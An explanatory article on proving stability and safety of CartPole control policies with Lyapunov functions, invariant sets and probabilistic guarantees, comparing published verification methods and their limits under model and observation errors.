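A system is *stable* around a target state if it stays close whenever it starts close enough, and *asymptotically stable* if it also returns to the target over time. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to the target. A *Lyapunov function* can prove that certain states belong to this region without simulating any episodes. It gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For a marble rolling to rest in a bowl, this number can be its total energy, which friction keeps reducing.

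A Cartpole with a continuous force allows a short proof for the pole. For small angles, the pole's angular acceleration without any force is $15.8\,\theta$, and each newton of force to the right subtracts about 1.46 rad/s². Suppose the controller sets the force so that

$$\ddot\theta = -4\theta - 4\dot\theta.$$

Let $u = \dot\theta + 2\theta$, and take $V = \theta^2 + u^2$ as the Lyapunov function. Since $\dot\theta = u - 2\theta$ and $\dot u = -2u$, its rate of change is

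$$\dot V = 2\theta u - 4\theta^2 - 4u^2 \le -3V,$$

because $2\theta u$ is never greater than $\theta^2 + u^2$. So $V$ always falls, by a rate of at least three times its value per second.

In the worst standard start, the pole leans by 0.05 rad and moves outward at 0.05 rad/s, so $u = 0.15$ and $V = 0.025$. Since $V$ can't rise and $\theta^2$ never exceeds $V$, the pole can't lean more than $\sqrt{0.025} = 0.158$ rad, or 9.1 degrees. The force needed is never more than about 1.4 newtons.

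The proof covers every pole angle and angular velocity in the start distribution, with no time limit. By contrast, after 100 perfect test episodes, a failure rate of up to about 3 percent would remain plausible. The proof also covers starts outside the standard range, such as a motionless pole leaning 5.4 degrees. A different Lyapunov function might show that the full region of attraction is larger. But the proof is only about the pole and doesn't guarantee that the cart stays on the track.

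For a neural-network policy, the hard part is finding a suitable function. Some researchers train a second network to serve as that function and use a solver to search for states where its output does not decrease.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) uses decision-tree policies, which are easier to analyse. It checks stability near the upright position. Stability isn't the right requirement for a task in which the cart keeps moving, so there it uses a linear approximation of the physics to check safety for the first ten steps (a fifth of a second at CartPole-v1's step length).

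### Proofs for trained networks

A policy in CartPole-v1 has to push at every step, so it cannot make the upright position asymptotically stable. To prove that the pole stays up, one can instead find an *invariant set*, a group of states that the system can never leave once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no state in which the pole has fallen, the pole will stay up forever.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) found such sets for neural networks in CartPole-v1. The method starts with the full set of standard starting states and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach one step later. It then repeats this from each new region. If a new region lies entirely inside the earlier ones, the system can never reach anything new, and the union of the regions is an invariant set. With a time step of 0.02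 seconds, successful proofs reached this point after an average of 100 steps, or two seconds of motion.

The calculation deliberately overestimates each region so that it includes every reachable state. But if the regions are much too large, they include states with a fallen pole that the real system would never reach, and the proof fails even for a safe policy. Proofs using simple boxes failed for every Cartpole policy. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with eight-sided regions that limit the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position or velocity.

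They tested six policies that they had trained with PPO on episodes of up to 8,000 steps. Training ended when the average over 50 episodes reached 7,950 steps, or after 20 million steps. At the standard time step, they proved three policies safe, in an average of 174 seconds. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, they proved four safe, in an average of 67 seconds. The other policies may also be safe, because the method was limited to 300 seconds per policy, and a failed proof doesn't show whether the policy is unsafe or the calculation was too imprecise.

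These proofs did not include the ends of the track, so a policy with a proof could still let the cart drift away and fail in the standard environment. The method may even favour such policies. It leaves the cart's position unrestricted, so the proof must cover the policy's ability to save the pole wherever the cart is, even far beyond the track. The linear rule with weights of 1, 2, 20 and 4 would fail this test. When the cart is ten units to the right of the centre, the rule's position term outweighs its angle term for any angle within the limit, so it would keep pushing right until the pole fell. A policy that ignored the cart's position would avoid this problem, but nothing would bring its cart back to the centre.

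*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) includes the cart in its requirement: the cart must always stay within one unit of the centre and the pole within a set angle. As printed, the requirement limits the angle on only one side, presumably by mistake. The policies receive only the cart's position and the pole's angle, and use memory to make up for the missing velocities. The method also searches for invariant sets, but these must include the network's memory as well as the state of the cart and pole.

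One of three policies met the requirement, with proofs that took 5 to 12 seconds each. The method showed in about two seconds that a second policy broke it. The third was much harder to analyse, and one check took more than two hours.

| | Bacci and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Every standard start | Cart centred, pole upright |
| Strictest angle limit proved | 12° | 4.5° |
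| Cart's position | Unlimited | Within 1 unit of the centre |
| Physics | Ranges that enclose the exact equations | Straight-line approximation |
| Time limit | None | None |

Neither proof covers the full task of keeping the pole up and the cart on the track from every standard start. The proofs also model the physics differently. Bacci and colleagues compute bounds that contain every possible result of each step, so their proof covers the simulator's own equations. A linear approximation can be very accurate, but a proof that uses one applies to CartPole-v1 only if the approximation error is too small to invalidate it.

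Some methods guarantee a minimum probability of success rather than certain success. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a policy to move the cart to a target area while keeping it within one unit of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees. Training took 44 minutes, and the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 95.26 percent. In 50,000 simulated runs, the policy broke the limits 515 times (1.03 percent). The guarantee allows for more than four times as many failures, so the simulations give a more precise estimate for this policy.

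### When the real cart differs

A proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) tested shields, which are filters that block actions classified as unsafe, on CartPole. One shield's definition of safety covered only the pole's angle. The shield met that definition, but the policy still performed poorly because episodes also end when the cart leaves the track.

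A proof also holds only for the model it uses. The Lyapunov proof above has a margin for error that can be calculated. If stronger gravity raises the coefficient of 15.8 by $\delta$ and the controller doesn't adjust, the bound becomes $\dot V \le -(3-\delta)V$. The proof therefore holds for gravity up to about 11.6 m/s², compared with the original 9.8. Friction, a delay or a different pole would each need its own calculation, and a proof with no margin might not hold after even a small change.

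Errors in the observations can also undermine a proof. If the controller in the Lyapunov example reads the pole's angle one degree too far to the right, the pole settles about five degrees to the left instead of returning to vertical, because gravity there balances the force the false reading produces. The pole stays within its limit, but the cart keeps accelerating and leaves the track within a few seconds.

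The method of Bacci and colleagues can account for such errors by considering every reading within a given distance of the true value. They tried this on a simulated cruise control, in which a policy keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They proved 20 of 22 policies safe with exact readings, but could prove only five safe with errors of up to 0.05 in the distance and speed readings. They didn't repeat this test on Cartpole, so their proofs for Cartpole apply only to policies with exact readings.
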